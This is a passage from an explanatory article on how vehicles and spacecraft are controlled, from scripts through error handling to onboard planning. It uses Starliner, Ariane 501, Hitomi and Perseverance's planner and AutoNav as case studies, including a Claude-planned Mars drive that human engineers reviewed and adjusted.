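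Starliner had navigation software and feedback control as well as timed commands, yet its failure was typical of a script. The clock ran properly and the thrusters fired as commanded, but the clock had started from the wrong value, so every action that depended on it was mistimed. Comparing the clock with an independent sign of progress, such as the moment of separation from the rocket, might have exposed the error.

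Although a script is easy to review, reading Starliner's planned sequence of events would not have revealed the mistake, which was in how the capsule determined the time. The investigators found a second software error, in the sequence for discarding the capsule's service module before re-entry, which engineers corrected during the flight. Tests before launch had missed both errors. NASA concluded that either one could have led to the loss of the capsule if people on the ground hadn't intervened, which they couldn't have done for a submersible under the ice.

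### Does it matter who writes the script?

People wrote the commands in the examples so far, but on 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove along the rim of Jezero Crater on routes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth. The rover covered 210 metres and then 246 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Rover routes consist of waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners had chosen them for 28 years, usually placing them no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with its waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the path from ten-metre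 segments, revised its own draft and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. A script makes this kind of check possible, and the check works the same way whoever wrote the script.

The two organisations describe the human role in planning the route differently. JPL presents the route as the work of an AI without input from human route planners, and mentions the simulation but no human changes. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that the model hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The accounts are compatible if JPL means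 only the first draft, but someone who read only JPL's announcement would probably think that nobody had changed the route.

The change was small, but it addressed the weakness of scripts. The model had planned from an incomplete view of the ground, and people with better information corrected the plan before the rover acted on it. Anthropic adds that the engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. That forecast came after two drives and was published by the company that makes the model.

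Perseverance still made some decisions after receiving its commands, because its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover building a height map of the ground as it drives on 10 December, repeatedly comparing several possible paths and choosing one. The rover needs waypoints because AutoNav can't see very far ahead.

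AutoNav does this same job between waypoints that a person has chosen. Here Claude wrote the plan instead, but the rover had no more freedom to depart from it. Of the four forms of control, the list of waypoints was still a script, with some onboard path-finding between entries. The AI model did its work on Earth, days or hours before the drive, so "AI-planned" does not mean that the rover chose its own waypoints.

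Two systems can also use the same algorithm but differ in whether people review its output. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* describes Copilot, a scheduling program that Perseverance's team was to use on Earth until the rover had its own scheduler. Both programs use the same core algorithm, but people can inspect and correct Copilot's timetable before they send it, while the rover's scheduler can revise the timetable during the day, when nobody is there to approve the change.

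## What does error handling add, and how does it fail?

The survey vehicle was lost because its script contained no instruction to check the battery. Error handling adds that check. The vehicle needs 10 units for the journey home and 10 in reserve, so the engineers store a rule alongside the script: if the battery falls to 20 units, stop the survey and return.

With the current at site A, the vehicle starts on site C with 25 units of battery and has used 5 of them when the rule stops the script at 20. The vehicle returns home with 10 units left and 18 points.

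The same rule works if the current is somewhere else. Suppose every site takes 50% more energy than planned. The vehicle leaves site A with 45 units and reaches the limit after using 25 of them at site B. It again returns with 10 units, but earns only 10 points. Unlike a script with branches, this rule depends only on how much energy is left. The planners can therefore use the ambitious plan, worth 24 points on a calm day, instead of dropping sites to leave an energy margin.

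However, the rule can only end the survey. The vehicle gained nothing from the 5 units it used at site C, which would have been enough to visit site D. The limit of 20 is also based on a journey home that takes 10 units. If the current raises that to 15, the vehicle arrives with 5, and the rule can't prevent this because the survey has already ended.

### Detecting a fault

In a draft handbook on fault management, NASA (2012) defines a failure as the unacceptable performance of a function, and a fault as the cause of a failure. A monitor on a vehicle usually detects only the failure. A low battery reading could mean a strong current, a damaged cell or a broken meter, and each needs a different response.

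The simplest monitors compare a reading with a limit, with an expected value or with the previous reading. A limit is hard to set because readings can be wrong. On a calm day, the survey vehicle finishes site C with exactly 20 units. If its meter reads 1 unit too low, the vehicle abandons site C just before the end and loses 6 points. If the meter reads 5 units too high, the vehicle turns back with only 15 units and arrives with 5, which breaks the hard constraint. Raising the limit reduces the danger from high readings but causes more needless early returns. ECSS requires enough space between normal readings and the limit to avoid false alarms without endangering the mission. The plan to visit A, B and C leaves no space because it uses the whole allowance.

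Sensors also give occasional false readings. Suppose the meter gives a false low reading once in every 10,000 samples, and the software takes one sample a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a rule that responds to every low reading produces $86{,}400 \times 10^{-4} \approx 8.6$ false alarms a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given three consecutive samples are all wrong is $(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}$.

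| Consecutive bad samples required | False alarms per day | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 0.00086 | About 3 years |
| 3 | 0.000000086 | About 32,000 years |

Two samples may be too few for a spacecraft, which can have hundreds of monitors. With 200 monitors, a two-sample rule gives a false alarm about every six days, while a three-sample rule gives one about every 160 years. The third sample adds one second of delay, which hardly matters for a battery.

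For this reason, ECSS forbids parameter monitors from triggering on a single sample. Engineers can use either consecutive samples or readings from more than one sensor. The choice matters because the figures in the table assume that bad readings are independent, and a sensor that freezes on a bad value will repeat it. If one bad reading in a hundred is the start of a freeze lasting a few seconds, the three-sample rule gives a false alarm about every 12 days, a million times more often than the table shows. A second sensor would expose the freeze, unless the same cause affects both.

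ECSS rules also require software to ignore readings that are no longer valid, such as the random output of a switched-off gyro (a rotation sensor). They require fault detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors from the ones that steer the craft. Otherwise one bad sensor can both send the craft off course and hide the error.

### From a retry to a spare unit

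Suppose a gyro on a spacecraft stops answering. ECSS requires the software to handle a failure at the lowest level that can cope with it, so the response might escalate like this:

1. Send the request again and read back the gyro's status.
2. After a set delay, switch to the spare gyro and check that it works.
3. If the spare doesn't answer either, restart the computer or change over the whole set of equipment that controls the craft's direction.
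4. If the craft still can't control its direction, enter safe mode.

A retry takes a moment, while safe mode stops the mission until people on the ground restart it. ECSS therefore allows safe mode only when a failure affects something critical to the whole craft. If a failed unit threatens the rest of the craft, for instance by draining the power supply, the software skips milder steps such as retrying and disables the unit or switches it off.

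Automatic switching can create an endless loop. If the two gyros share a broken cable, the software detects a failure in the first and switches to the second, then detects a failure there and switches back, and could continue forever. ECSS prevents this by forbidding an automatic local return to a unit already marked as suspect. After one switch, a higher level of the system has to handle the problem. A restart of the whole system may still bring a suspect unit back into use, because there may be no better option by then.

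People on the ground must also be able to disable each fault-handling function, except passive hardware such as fuses. Otherwise, a permanently broken sensor would trigger the same response after every recovery. A disabled function must stay disabled during normal operations until people enable it again, so that a routine change of mode can't bring back the false alarms. Because someone could switch off the craft's protection by accident, ECSS requires a safeguard on the command that disables safe mode, such as a separate command to unlock it first.

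The software may have to suspend the script during a recovery. If an engine burn was due at noon and the script resumes at two o'clock, the craft will be in a different place and a late burn could be disastrous. The software must therefore never run commands whose time passed while the script was suspended.

### What safe mode gives up

NASA describes entering safe mode as a change of goal, in which the craft keeps some goals and abandons others. A space telescope, for example, stops observing but keeps controlling its power, temperature and radio contact. This is still error handling, because people chose beforehand which goals it keeps.

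Engineers can't list every fault that might make safe mode necessary, so NASA's draft advises them to design for conditions. The craft should be able to recover from a loss of power or direction whatever the cause, even if nobody can think of a fault that would produce it. The survey vehicle's battery rule has the same advantage. ECSS adds that safe mode must not rely on values left over from earlier modes, with exceptions for some saved data such as which units are working. This helps prevent the error that caused the emergency from carrying over into safe mode. If the craft can't reach safe mode, perhaps because a solar flare has disrupted its star-tracking sensor, it enters a more basic survival mode. It can then keep trying to reach safe mode automatically, if people have left that function enabled.

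Stopping is sometimes the wrong response to a failure. A probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine within a short period or it will fly past. According to NASA's draft, events like this usually need a "fail-operational" response, which keeps the essential function going despite the failure.

The time available also limits what error handling can do. NASA's draft defines "time to criticality" as the time a failure takes to spread until it irrevocably compromises an objective. If that takes two seconds, a monitor that waits three seconds for confirmation will react too late, however few false alarms it gives. NASA accepts in its software engineering handbook that some catastrophic faults can't be detected or isolated in time and that recovery isn't always possible.

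### Lost links and geofences

Small drones use simpler versions of these responses. In a typical lost-link return, the drone waits a few seconds for the radio signal to come back. If it doesn't, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies to a stored home position and lands. The wait has the same purpose as repeated samples on a spacecraft, since it prevents a brief dropout from ending the flight.

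The return works only if the pilot's settings still suit the situation. A crane on the way home may be taller than the preset height, or a headwind may be too strong for the battery. A drone that took off from a moving boat may return to its launch point after the boat has moved on, leaving only open water below.

A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates, often with a maximum height. When the drone's estimated position crosses it, the software makes the drone stop, turn back or land. Confirming the breach takes time here too. At 15 metres a second, a drone that needs three position samples, taken one second apart, can travel up to 45 metres beyond the line before it reacts. The stored boundary therefore has to be at least that far inside the real one, with extra room for braking. Even with this margin, a drone whose satellite-navigation receiver is wrong by 100 metres can cross the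 real boundary without triggering the rule.

Returning home can conflict with obeying the geofence, because a straight line home may cross a forbidden area. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. ECSS requires the same for spacecraft, where two recoveries may run at once.

### When the rules multiply

Each of these rules is easy to understand on its own. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) describes what happened as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) used more of them over three generations of spacecraft.

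The Advanced Composition Explorer, launched in 1997 to monitor the Sun, had 64 rules. Each compared a single reading with one or two fixed values and issued a command if the comparison was true a set number of times. Later missions were more complicated, so engineers allowed rules to combine several readings, to switch other rules on and off, and to interrupt less urgent responses. By 2002 the comet probe CONTOUR had 259 rules, and APL's engineers had begun to use rules for routine operations as well as faults.

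The number of rules then fell to 208 on MESSENGER, which went to Mercury, but the average rule grew from 2.4 values on CONTOUR to 10.2. Multiplying the number of rules by their average size gives about 620 for CONTOUR and 2,120 for MESSENGER, and on this basis Cancro calls MESSENGER's system roughly 3.5 times as complex. The measure is crude, since one long calculation may be easier to check than two short rules that switch each other off. If anything, it understates the problem, because it leaves out interactions between rules, and 208 rules make 21,528 possible pairs.

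This made testing slow. On STEREO, a later pair of solar observatories, people needed 12 months to test 66 requirements, or about 14 hours of work for each. Although the missions had similar basic duties, none reused another's rules. Cancro concluded that APL had pushed the method to its practical limits. The article also introduced APL's replacement for the method, but the figures support the conclusion. People can review a short list of rules much as they review a script, but they can't do this when the behaviour depends on how hundreds of rules interact.

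### Ariane 501: shutting down equipment that worked

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired. The rocket had two identical guidance units to measure its direction and movement, one in use and the other running as a spare.

Both units were still running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, one of the routine's values exceeded 32,767, the largest number that the software's 16-bit format could hold.

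This caused a software exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal work. The stored response was to report the failure, save a record of it and shut down the unit's processor. The spare unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one data cycle (about 72 milliseconds) later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

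Shutting down the faulty unit and switching to the spare would have been sensible for a random hardware failure. If each unit independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking during the flight, both would break only once in 100 million flights. But as with the frozen sensor, the failures weren't independent. Both units ran the same software on nearly the same measurements, so a design error that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other.

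The board concluded that the units were healthy and could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's direction. Restarting them wasn't possible, because a unit can't easily recalculate its direction in flight. There was also no time, since the rocket began to disintegrate just over two seconds after the units stopped.

Engineers had considered this type of error before the launch. They identified seven values that might grow too large and protected four of them. To limit the processor's workload, they left the other three unprotected, believing that those values were physically limited or had plenty of margin. The Lions board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

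### Hitomi: a rescue that broke the satellite

Ariane's error handling failed almost instantly, whereas *Hitomi*, a Japanese X-ray telescope, was destroyed on 26 March 2016, more than six hours after its first error. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs the sequence from telemetry and simulations.

The satellite measured its rotation with gyros and corrected their errors with a star tracker, a camera that works out direction from the positions of stars. At about 04:10 Japanese time, after a turn towards a new target, the software restarted this correction. Its estimate of the gyros' error normally started too high and came down as data arrived from the tracker. This time the tracker briefly lost its lock on the stars, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was turning at that rate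 when it was still, and the satellite began to turn when the software used spinning wheels inside the craft to counteract the motion.

The tracker was working steadily again by about 04:14. However, to filter out noise, engineers had set the software to ignore tracker readings that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. The difference grew at 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed 1 degree in less than three minutes, and from then on the software rejected the tracker's correct readings.

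Another check should have detected that the satellite was no longer facing the Sun properly. *Hitomi* had a sun sensor, but its accurate range was 20 degrees, and the satellite could normally point up to 30 degrees away from the Sun. Using the sensor might have caused unnecessary emergency stops and reduced observing time. The engineers therefore based the check on the software's estimate of direction, the same figure that had gone wrong. ECSS's requirement for independent fault detection addresses this weakness.

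The engineers had also considered an automatic alarm for when the software kept rejecting a tracker's data. They left this monitoring to ground staff instead, but JAXA found that the people responsible had not communicated the procedure adequately. Telemetry from three contacts that morning showed the satellite pointing in an abnormal direction, but nobody stopped the rotation.

The satellite was then turning slightly more slowly than the hour hand of a clock. The wheels gradually approached the limit of what they could absorb, and soon after 10:04 the software started a thruster-based safe mode that was supposed to stop the rotation and point the solar panels at the Sun. Instead, the thrusters accelerated the rotation until the panels and an extended boom broke off at about 10:37. JAXA's analysis suggests that the panels could withstand up to about 150 degrees a second, roughly 25,000 times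 the rate before safe mode began.

The thruster settings were wrong. Operators had uploaded them on 28 February, after the satellite extended its boom, which changed its balance. An employee of a support company had typed in some of the figures by hand and hadn't known to convert the negative ones to positive. Nobody checked the result in the simulator. The settings had no visible effect for almost four weeks, until an emergency made the software use them.

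The software on both vehicles followed its stored rules, but a stored response depends on a correct diagnosis. Ariane's response was designed for a hardware failure, when the cause was a design error. The checks on *Hitomi* accepted a false estimate of direction as true. That error explains the long delay on *Hitomi* but not the break-up, because safe mode was a reasonable response by then and failed only because of its settings.

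Better diagnosis is possible. In 1999 NASA tested software on the Deep Space 1 probe that used a model of the craft to infer which part had failed. But even a perfect diagnosis would not have corrected *Hitomi*'s thruster settings. Emergency responses need particularly careful checks because they may not run until the vehicle depends on them. Ariane 5's inquiry board found that a ground test using the rocket's predicted flight path would have exposed the guidance error. When JAXA simulated *Hitomi*'s settings after the loss, the simulated satellite also spun faster and faster.

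## How does a vehicle change its own plan?

With a strong current at site A, the battery rule could only end the survey, and it did so partway through site C. A planner can act sooner. The vehicle leaves site A with 45 units and must keep 20 for the journey home and the reserve, which leaves 25 available for the survey. Sites B and C would take 40, but sites B and D take exactly 25. The planner therefore replaces C with D, without anyone having to think of that plan beforehand, and the vehicle gets home with 10 units and 23 points. In the same current, the battery rule earned 18 points and the script lost the vehicle.

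### What a planner needs

A planner works from a model, which is a description of the available tasks, the vehicle's state and its resources. For site B, the model might contain this:

| Item | Entry for site B |
|---|---|
| Duration | 40 minutes |
| Precondition | The vehicle is at site B and its sonar is on |
| Effect | The vehicle has site B's measurements in its memory |
| Resource use | 20 units of energy |
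| Time limits | Start between 10:00 and 14:00 |
| Priority | 8 points |

Preconditions and effects let the software put tasks in a workable order. If a measurement has the precondition "sonar on", the task that switches on the sonar has to come first. The resource entries let the software add up a plan's energy use before the vehicle commits to it.

The planner on NASA's Perseverance rover needs similar entries for each activity: an earliest and a latest start time, a cutoff time, and conditions on the status of other activities (JPL, 2025). For example, the rover should wait until a drive has finished before photographing its new surroundings.

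The wording of such a condition can change which activities go ahead. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes a test with four activities in a chain, in which the second ran so long that the third no longer fitted. The fourth dropped out too when each activity required the one before it to have "finished", but it went ahead when the condition was "finished or not scheduled". With the stricter wording, one missed photograph could cancel the rest of the day's activities, but the looser wording would be a mistake if the fourth activity needed the third one's results.

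### Filling the plan in order of priority

The simplest way to build a plan is to place one task at a time:

1. Take the task with the highest priority.
2. Find all the times when it could start without breaking a limit.
3. Place it at one of those times and subtract the resources it will use.
4. Move on to the next task, and leave out any task that no longer fits.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes how Perseverance's planner narrows down the times when an activity can start. Suppose a one-hour drive may start between 11:00 and 14:00, but the motors are too cold until 11:30 and the rover can't drive during a radio session from 12:00 to 12:30. Even a drive that started at 11:30 would overlap with the session, so the drive has to start between 12:30 and 14:00.

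This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the option that looks best at each step and never goes back. If the priorities in the survey follow the points, it picks A, B and C before launch, which is the best plan. After the overrun at site A, it again makes the best choice available by picking B, skipping C because it doesn't fit, and adding D.

The greedy algorithm can choose badly, though. Suppose the vehicle sets out with only 75 units, which leaves 45 for the survey. The algorithm takes site A first because A is worth the most. After that only D fits, and the survey earns 15 points. Sites B, C and D would have used all 45 units and earned 19 points.

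Ranking the sites by points per unit of energy would give the best plan in that case, but not in the original one. With 70 units available, the algorithm would choose D, B and A for 23 points and miss the plan worth 24. To be certain of finding the best plan, the software has to compare combinations of sites. Four sites have only 16 combinations, but a list of 100 activities, the most that Perseverance's operators can supply, has $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$, even ignoring start times. Better search methods can rule out most of these without examining them, but the time they need is hard to predict. On a small onboard computer, it is therefore usually better to produce a decent plan on time than to risk a delay by searching for the best one.

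### Repairing a broken plan

A planner can also keep the old plan and fix what is wrong with it. In this method, called iterative repair, the planner projects the plan forward to find conflicts. It then picks a conflict, tries a change such as moving, deleting or adding a task, and projects the plan again. It repeats this until it finds no more conflicts or runs out of time.

After site A, the survey's old plan is to visit B and C and then go home. The vehicle is projected to have 25 units left after B, 5 after C and −5 on arrival, which is 15 short of the required reserve. Deleting either site would save 20 units, so the software deletes C, which is worth less. The vehicle is now projected to arrive with 15 units, so the plan is valid with 5 to spare. A further pass adds site D and reaches the same 23 points as before.

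Repair leaves most of the plan unchanged, which suits operators who want to recognise what the vehicle is doing (Harris edits plans for the same reason). But the result depends on which repair the software tries first. If it had deleted B, it would have ended up with A, C and D, worth 21 points. One repair can also cause another conflict. For example, moving an observation out of a radio session can push it into the dark. The software therefore needs a limit on how long it keeps trying.

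Both methods depend on an accurate model. The new plan to visit B and D has no slack and assumes that the current affected only site A. If every site takes 50% more energy than planned and the vehicle goes to B next, the vehicle still needs the battery rule, which again cuts the visit short and brings it home with 10 points.

If it visits D first, D takes 7.5 units instead of 5. The planner then has 17.5 units left, finds that B no longer fits, and sends the vehicle home with 15 points, the most it could have earned after site A in these conditions. The planner's model was equally wrong in both cases, but visiting the site that needed fewer units first exposed the error while the vehicle still had enough left to absorb it. Engineers could also have the planner raise its estimates for the remaining sites as soon as A overran. Here, that would have sent the vehicle straight to D, but if the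 current was only at A, the vehicle would have skipped B unnecessarily.

### A planner, an executive and fault protection

A planner may need minutes to produce a new plan, but a stuck valve needs a response sooner than that. Engineers therefore usually put an executive below the planner. This is software that carries out the plan, checks each step and reports success or failure. Fault protection runs below both the planner and the executive.

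The Earth-imaging satellite Earth Observing-1 used this arrangement. Its planner, CASPER, was built at JPL and used iterative repair. The layers worked on different timescales:

| Layer | Typical timescale | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (CASPER) | Tens of minutes | Selected and timed the observations |
| Executive | Seconds | Turned each observation into commands and checked the results |
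| Flight software and fault protection | Continuous | Controlled the equipment and kept it within safe limits |

Suppose the satellite has to photograph a volcano. CASPER schedules the image, the turn towards the target and the memory to store the data. The executive issues the commands in order and checks that the instrument is ready. If it isn't, the executive can try again within seconds. If that fails too, the executive reports the failure, and CASPER has to schedule something else for that time. If CASPER or the executive requests a dangerous action, the fault protection can still block it or shut equipment down, because it doesn't depend on either of them.

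The satellite also analysed some of its images onboard. When its software found signs of an event such as an eruption, CASPER could replace a planned observation with another look at the same place, without waiting for people to examine the first image.

Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that CASPER was in operational use on the Earth Observing-1 satellite for more than 12 years between 2003 and 2017. Deep Space 1's planner, by comparison, ran for 48 hours in 1999. Earth Observing-1 therefore showed that an onboard planner could do routine work for years, not just pass a demonstration. But it was an easier case than a rover because, as Reich and Chien point out, conditions vary less in orbit than on Mars and an orbiter's activities are more predictable.

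### Perseverance's planner and its slow computer

Perseverance's planner runs on a 133 MHz processor that it shares with about 90 other software tasks. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. The rover also has a harder scheduling problem than the survey vehicle. It uses more power while awake than its generator supplies, so the planner has to schedule periods of sleep. How much heating its motors and instruments need depends on the time of day they are used, which the planner has not yet set.

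JPL's engineers simplified the problem so that the computer could handle it. The planner places activities greedily, in priority order, and treats the temperature as constant within each 10-minute interval. It also considers only part of the operators' list at a time, adding more activities as the rover completes earlier ones. Gaines reports that producing a schedule took 6 seconds on average during the first year.

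Even so, the planner can't produce a new schedule every time something runs a few seconds late. A separate program, the plan controller, checks the schedule about once a second and makes small changes. Suppose a drive is due at noon, but the rover finishes its photographs at 11:30 and its motors are warm by 11:40. The controller can start the drive at 11:40 if the operators' time limits allow it. If the motors are still cold at noon, the controller delays the drive. If the delay grows too long, the controller rejects the drive, and the planner tries to fit it in later.

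The planner makes a new schedule only after certain events, such as the rover waking up, an activity failing, or an activity ending much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers it about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien counted between 5 and 55 rounds of scheduling per Martian day, with an average of about 16. At 6 seconds each, 16 rounds take 96 seconds.

Replanning too often would leave less time for new activities. Planning takes time, so an activity due to start in a few seconds may be late by the time the new schedule is ready. The planner therefore leaves a short "commit window" at the start of each new schedule, in which it can't place anything new and the controller deals with whatever is already due. If the window lasted 60 seconds and the planner ran 55 times in a day, up to 55 minutes could be unavailable for new activities.

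A planner that ran constantly would also take processor time from other software. JPL gave the planner a higher priority than the software that steers the rover around obstacles, so scheduling can briefly delay a drive. A throttle limits how often the planner can run. Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the engineers considered adjusting the commit window to suit each calculation but judged the gain too small to justify the extra code and testing.

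Most of the layers below the planner were already there to protect the rover from human mistakes. Gaines explains that the planner starts command sequences that people have written, as the old master sequence did, rather than operating the equipment directly. It can't move radio sessions, and its requests to sleep go through the same checks as requests from Earth. JPL added fault monitors for the battery estimate and for errors in the plan.

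### How JPL put the planner in charge

Development of the planner began in 2016, but it was not in control when Perseverance landed in February 2021. By the time the main tests began, the team had plans and telemetry from hundreds of days on Mars, which it could convert into plans for the new software. Reich and Chien report that the team therefore dropped its formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have run the planner under many randomly varied conditions. They say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing.

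The team mostly tested one capability at a time, such as managing the battery, merging the heating for two activities, or waking the rover. Tests of earlier onboard planners had relied more on whole scenarios. A rover's day can unfold in too many ways for that, since any activity can end early, run late or fail, and each outcome can change the rest of the schedule. The team ran 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Parjan and Gaines note that several of the critical problems concerned heating.

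Between May and July 2023, the team tried the planner on Mars in three stages, which Waldram (2025), in *Operations Rollout*, describes:

- The planner controlled the rover for about half an hour, with dummy activities that moved no equipment.
- It then managed radio sessions, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities.
- Finally, it ran a full Martian day of real science and engineering work.

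After a two-week rehearsal in August with a near-identical rover on Earth, the planner took over routine operations on 5 October 2023.

In the first release, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but they had to stay in order. This limited how the planner could use the energy it saved. Parjan and Gaines estimated that the rover was losing 20% of the savings because its battery had reached its charging limit.

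The second release let the planner reorder activities within the operators' limits. Its last planned features came into use in May 2024. It also introduced optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy left. In the survey, visiting site D would be an optional activity. The first release could have brought the vehicle home early but could not have sent it to D.

Waldram lists several features that JPL built but never used, including preferred start times and a way to optimise data volume. Their benefit didn't justify testing them and preparing operators to use them.

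### What the planner gained

Within two weeks of the switch, on days 942 and 947 of the mission, Perseverance tried to collect rock samples and failed. The planner shut the rover down after each failure, whereas a fixed script would have kept it awake for the rest of the time set aside for sampling. Moffi and colleagues put the energy saved at about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and the rover could try again the next day instead of recharging.

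Drives became longer too, because the rover could start them as soon as it finished earlier work. The planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, and up to 75 metres to a single drive. The 800 metres is about 6% of the 13 km that the rover had covered under the planner by January 2025.

Heating with less margin also improved some of the science. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, works best in a narrow temperature range. When start times were fixed, it often got warmer than ideal while waiting to begin. The planner can start heating later if the day is mild, or start the observation sooner if the instrument warms quickly.

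Chien gives the most recent detailed figures. By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, and the rover had completed 11,864 of the activities people requested. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, which added about 7.7% to the rover's planned activities. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 days by December 2025.

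These results all come from JPL, and most compare what the rover did with what people predicted it would do, not with a second rover following fixed scripts over the same days. The predictions were also cautious. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, acknowledge that the power model on Earth still has a lot of unused margin. If 96% of the "optional" activities fit, a more accurate model on Earth could probably have included many of them as ordinary activities. Onboard planning still deserves much of the credit, because no model on Earth could have predicted that the drill would fail on day 942.

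### Schedules that surprised the operators

Some of the planner's choices look odd to experienced operators. A person might delay an activity until the afternoon, when it needs less heating, but the planner usually starts it as early as the operators allow, even if that uses more energy. Hazelrig and colleagues trained people to expect this about nine times out of ten. JPL then built a tool on Earth that narrows the permitted times to favour those that use less energy. This gives the planner fewer bad options but doesn't improve how it chooses among them.

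The battery caused a less obvious problem. The rover charges while it sleeps, so when the battery is almost full, the planner keeps the computer awake to avoid overcharging. This is reasonable at that moment, but Waldram explains that staying awake can leave the battery lower than releasing the surplus through resistors would, so the rover starts the next activity with less energy.

The planner can also drop an activity that has a narrow time window. If the equipment is colder than expected, heating takes longer and pushes the start past the latest permitted time. The planner then drops the activity, although the rover could have done it a few minutes later. When an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, JPL's software now adds a dummy activity that makes the rover start heating 20 minutes earlier. The earlier heating uses some of the energy that the planner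 was supposed to save.

Inaccurate models contribute to these problems. In March 2025 the mission was still using three power models that nobody had reconciled. Hazelrig and colleagues write that workarounds for heating, which operators can't see, sometimes make the rover appear to disobey the laws of physics. They warn that such a failure damages operators' confidence more than a simple command error does, because it is harder to identify or correct.

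The team originally planned to explore many outcomes of each plan, but settled on simulating the most likely one. Operators limit how far the other outcomes can differ from it by restricting which activities may overlap and which must wait for others. They don't let the planner choose between entirely different days, so the rover won't drill a rock when they expect it to drive.

Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six of the 25 involved failed activities, and the team found far more of the problems on Earth than on the rover. None forced the mission to go back to fixed scripts, although it still uses them during safe mode, software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars. This is a good record for a planner that reschedules the rover's activities about 16 times a day, though the planner's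 narrow powers probably explain a lot of it.

### Finding another route

The planner chooses when Perseverance drives, while AutoNav chooses the path between waypoints. AutoNav builds a height map of the ground by comparing images from a pair of cameras. It then rules out places that are too steep or rocky, and any "keep-out zones" that people have drawn, and looks for a path that keeps factors such as distance and risk low. The rover drives a short way and repeats the process with new images.

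Because the rover sees only the nearby ground, a good first choice can turn out badly. Suppose it can pass a ridge by a 24-metre route on the left or a 30-metre route on the right. It goes left, and after 10 metres it finds deep sand across the whole path. It has to drive 10 metres back and then 30 metres round the other side, for a total of 50 metres. Replanning gets the rover past the ridge, but a map from orbit that showed the sand would have saved 20 metres.

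The benefits are nevertheless large. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance drove 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, a record for one Martian day, and steered around obstacles by itself for 403 of those metres. The paper also says that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Its breakdown puts 75% of the distance in the mode that steers around obstacles and 23% in a mode that only follows the path sent from Earth, so the 90% figure must use a broader definition of "autonomous".

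People still set the limits within which AutoNav searches, and those limits can be too cautious or not cautious enough. The software originally would not drive on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a figure based on how a test rover performed in pure sand on Earth. This limit worked on the floor of Jezero Crater, but for about two months in 2024, steeper or rockier ground made autonomous driving impossible. Engineers later raised the limit after simulations showed that this was acceptable. But the team also expected one slope on the crater rim to be simple because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was much looser than it looked, and the rover slipped so much that several drives stopped early. Drivers eventually got it up the slope by heading for firmer ground where rocks showed through.

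AutoNav also needs an estimate of the rover's position. Perseverance measures its movement by tracking features between images, which has worked 99.83% of the time. On one 75-metre stretch near the top of the rim, the ground had so few features that the method failed 34 times, which is 42% of all its failures up to December 2025. The rover's fault rules stopped the drives on the first two days. For the third day, operators switched off the usual rule and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres, because the ground was firm and the rover was unlikely to get stuck.

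Small position errors add up over a long drive, and a rover can't reliably avoid a keep-out zone if its position estimate is wrong. In February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive, Perseverance compared its images with an orbital map stored onboard and corrected its position without help from Earth. It did the calculation on a spare processor that isn't protected against radiation and has faulty memory, so it accepted the answer only when two runs agreed. The first run failed, but the next two gave identical results. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

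## How does a vehicle work from goals?

A goal-based vehicle can add activities that people didn't list, whereas Perseverance's planner can move, delay or drop listed activities but can't add new ones. A goal-based vehicle starts from an outcome, such as "find any leaks along this pipeline and return with 10 units of energy". It has to turn that outcome into tasks, choose among goals when it can't achieve them all, and form or drop goals when events don't match its model.

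### Turning an outcome into tasks

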